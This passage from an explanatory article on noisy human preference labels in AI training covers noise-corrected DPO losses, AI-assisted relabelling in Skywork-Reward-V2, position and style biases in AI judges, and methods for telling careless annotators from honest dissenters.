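(1 − ε) × L(recorded) + ε × L(reversed)

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose a noise-corrected loss, which subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

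[(1 − ε) × L(recorded) − ε × L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction makes the errors cancel, so training behaves on average as if every label were right. Suppose the true label is A. The data records A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. Averaged over both cases, the penalty for A has weight [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1, and the penalty for B has weight [ε(1 − ε) − ε(1 − ε)]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 0.

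Take the earlier pair on which 90% of careful annotators prefer A but 20% of the labels are reversed. With ε set to 0.2 and plenty of labels, the results are:

| Loss | Fitted share for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74% | 1.05 |
| Label smoothing | 64% | 0.59 |
| Noise-corrected | 90% | 2.20 |

Label errors make the learned gap between two responses too narrow, and label smoothing narrows it further. The advantage of smoothing is that it limits the model's confidence to 80% when a pair has only one label, while ordinary training pushes it towards certainty. The noise-corrected loss takes larger steps than either. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that, compared with ordinary DPO, these steps go further in the right direction when a label is correct and further in the wrong direction when it isn't.

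In the film review experiment described earlier, the noise-corrected loss raised DPO's score from 0.88 to 0.99, the same as with clean labels, while label smoothing lowered it to 0.83. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, the noise-corrected loss raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94, and smoothing raised it to 0.87. The noise-corrected loss had a smaller advantage on Anthropic's conversations, where DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51% with the noise-corrected loss, 46% with the ordinary loss and 39% with smoothing.

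Both formulas use one value of ε for every pair, and the cancellation works only if that value is right. The proofs assume that the developer knows it, but in practice Ray Chowdhury and colleagues choose it by testing several values on held-out data. If the true rate in the example is 20% but the developer assumes 10%, the fitted share for A is 80%. If the developer assumes 30%, the target is 110%, which is impossible, so training keeps widening the gap as long as it runs. The same thing can happen with the correct average rate if errors are rare on easy pairs and common on hard ones.

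The correction also assumes that errors don't depend on what the answers contain. In the earlier example where every annotator gave B three extra points, A got only 31% of the labels. A noise-corrected loss with ε at 0.2 would lower that share further, to 18%. It would also turn an honest 60/40 split in taste into 67/33, because the formula treats part of the minority as mistakes.

### Relabelling with AI help

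Instead of correcting for errors on average, a developer can try to fix the labels themselves. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Their process combines annotators with language models:

1. A language model describes each pair, including the type of task, how controversial it is and what a good answer needs.
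2. Annotators check a small set of pairs. They must use a search engine for facts and have a language model run any code. They may consult chatbots, but they make the final decision.
3. A reward model learns from pairs that language models have labelled, and the researchers test it on the pairs that people checked.
4. For each mistake, a search finds up to eight similar pairs among the unchecked ones. Several language models label these after seeing similar examples that people have checked.
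5. The researchers repeat steps 3 and 4 over eight rounds, which produce about a million pairs.
6. Reward models and language models filter the remaining millions without human help. One filter keeps a label only if it agrees with a reward model trained purely on human-checked pairs and with at least one other automatic judge.

The best model trained on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. The previous best open reward model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Liu and colleagues then reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added these pairs to the training data, which raised the average to 88.6. Many of the discarded labels must therefore have been wrong by the benchmarks' standards.

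In an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought no improvement over the small starting set. Filtering by language models alone, without human examples, raised the average score by only 0.1 points in a test of one round. Checking by people helped more, but how much depended on what they had to work with:

| How people checked the labels | Average score |
|---|---|
| No additional checked pairs | 71.0 |
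| Saw only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also saw the language model's description of the pair | 72.1 |
| Also followed the full instructions and used search engines and chatbots | 74.2 |

The same annotators worked on a different set of pairs in each condition. Reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before any checking, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided checking could be due to the choice of pairs. The 3.2-point gain with every tool is more convincing. It fits the evidence that annotators overrate confident answers partly because checking facts is hard work. However, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the annotators and how much from the chatbots they consulted.

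The early rounds included all the pairs that people had originally labelled, so the millions of pairs handled by the automatic filters had labels from other sources. The project is therefore better evidence about cleaning machine-made preference data than about correcting human mistakes.

### Whether AI labels escape human failures

Using a language model to label pairs avoids some causes of careless work, such as boredom and rushing because of pay, but it doesn't avoid bias. Horter and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found amplified cognitive biases in language models' moral decisions. In their own tests, two small models chose the unbiased answer only 42% and 46% of the time before training.

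AI judges can also favour whichever answer comes first. Horter and colleagues therefore had one of their judges assess every pair in both orders and combined the results, while Liu and colleagues randomised the order. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 70% of the time, averaging over both orders gives each answer 50%. Swapping the order can't remove a preference for long answers or for the judge's own writing style, because neither depends on position. Liu and colleagues also combined the votes of several models to reduce the influence of any single one. This helps against a model's preference for its own style, but not against a preference for long answers that all the models share.

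Reward models are AI judges too, and their sensitivity to style is easier to measure. RM-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks, presents the same content in plainer and more elaborate versions that differ in length and layout. Liu and colleagues report how often reward models preferred the better answer:

| Reward model | Better answer more elaborate | Similar style | Worse answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
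| Skywork's earlier model, 27 billion parameters | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

When the better response had the less appealing style, the earlier Skywork model did worse than chance. The newer one did much better, so careful curation can reduce this bias, but its accuracy still fell by more than ten percentage points from the easiest condition to the hardest.

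*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical procedure for testing whether a model's labels are good enough to replace those of human annotators. On subjective tasks such as spotting hate speech, a model could pass by matching the majority, even if its labels never reflect the views of annotators who disagree. The paper therefore suggests giving extra weight to items that a single annotator flags as a problem, or to annotators from minority groups, though a developer must then judge whose dissent should count.

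### When dissent looks like error

Dawid and Skene's method can give high reliability ratings to annotators who share a bias. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo label 100 pairs of answers. All three agree on 70, and on the other 30 Ben and Cleo choose the longer answer while Ana chooses the shorter. The method will rate Ben and Cleo at 100% and Ana at 70%, whether Ana was careless, prefers short answers or was the only one to notice that the long answers were wrong.

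Fleisig and colleagues measured how often filters wrongly flag dissenting annotators as careless. They needed data in which every label was still available and earlier quality checks had already identified the spammers, meaning people who don't do the task properly. Of the 22 datasets they considered, only two qualified. One was the DICES safety dataset, in which 19 of the 123 annotators were spammers. The other was a survey of crowd workers about their work, in which 40 of the 207 respondents were spammers.

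They ranked annotators by three measures of reliability and removed the lowest-ranked. The first was each annotator's average Cohen's kappa with all the others. The second, CrowdTruth, also measures agreement but adjusts for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, is related to Dawid and Skene's method and estimates how often each annotator spams and which labels they tend to give when they do.

On DICES, kappa and MACE identified spammers best when they removed only 2% to 4% of annotators. On the survey, no filter was ever more accurate than assuming everyone was genuine. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of people, the average labels moved further from those of the genuine annotators. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of opinion most.

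The filters failed partly because they were suited to the wrong behaviour. They worked well on simulated spammers who answered at random, but most real spammers had much the same pattern of answers as everyone else. The real spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. If 70% of careful ratings are "safe", someone who always clicks "safe" will match 70% of them. Two careful people with different views may match each other less often than that.

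Randomizing the order of answers in preference pairs would expose an annotator who always clicks the first answer, but not someone who always picks the longer answer without reading. Someone who does this may agree with the majority very often. The records of who was a spammer also came from imperfect checks, so some apparent failures may be errors in the records. Still, Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering changed many harm labels, which is consistent with the danger of removing too many annotators.

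Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG, a method for separating careless labels from honest dissent, which distributional reward models can also confuse. It extends MACE by allowing each group of annotators to have its own true label for every item. Annotators who disagree with the majority but agree with their own group keep a high reliability rating, while those who agree with neither get a low one.

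A simulation tested NUTMEG with 150 annotators, about 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and five labels per item. Methods that assume a single truth became less accurate for the minority as the groups disagreed on more items. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' opinions. Its reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. When the average rate of spam rose from zero to 25%, NUTMEG's accuracy for the minority fell by about four percentage points.

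Capturing a minority's opinions accurately takes many more labels per item when the minority is small. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on its opinions. At 10%, even 15 labels per item were not enough to reach that accuracy, because many items had hardly any labels from the minority.

On real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted different groups' ratings of politeness better than models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or every individual label. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than the others. The researchers think people's views on offensiveness may not have followed the demographic groups in that data. NUTMEG assumes that everyone in a group agrees when they are paying attention. This is doubtful, because Ali and colleagues found low agreement within political and ethnic groups. NUTMEG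 also requires developers to collect annotators' personal information or infer groups from their answers, and it would treat a bias shared by a whole group as the group's true opinion.

Whether a dissenting label needs correction also depends on why the developer asked for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgement, annotators who provide evidence, and annotators who have authority over how the model should behave. If annotators are applying the designers' guidelines, a label that departs from those guidelines is a mistake. If annotators have authority, the developer can't dismiss a minority's choice as an error simply because most people chose differently.

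Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and treating each in the way that suits it. For the question about cooked rice, annotators could choose the more accurate answer and, separately, the one with the better tone. The developer could then check the accuracy labels against food safety advice and keep the full range of opinion on tone.
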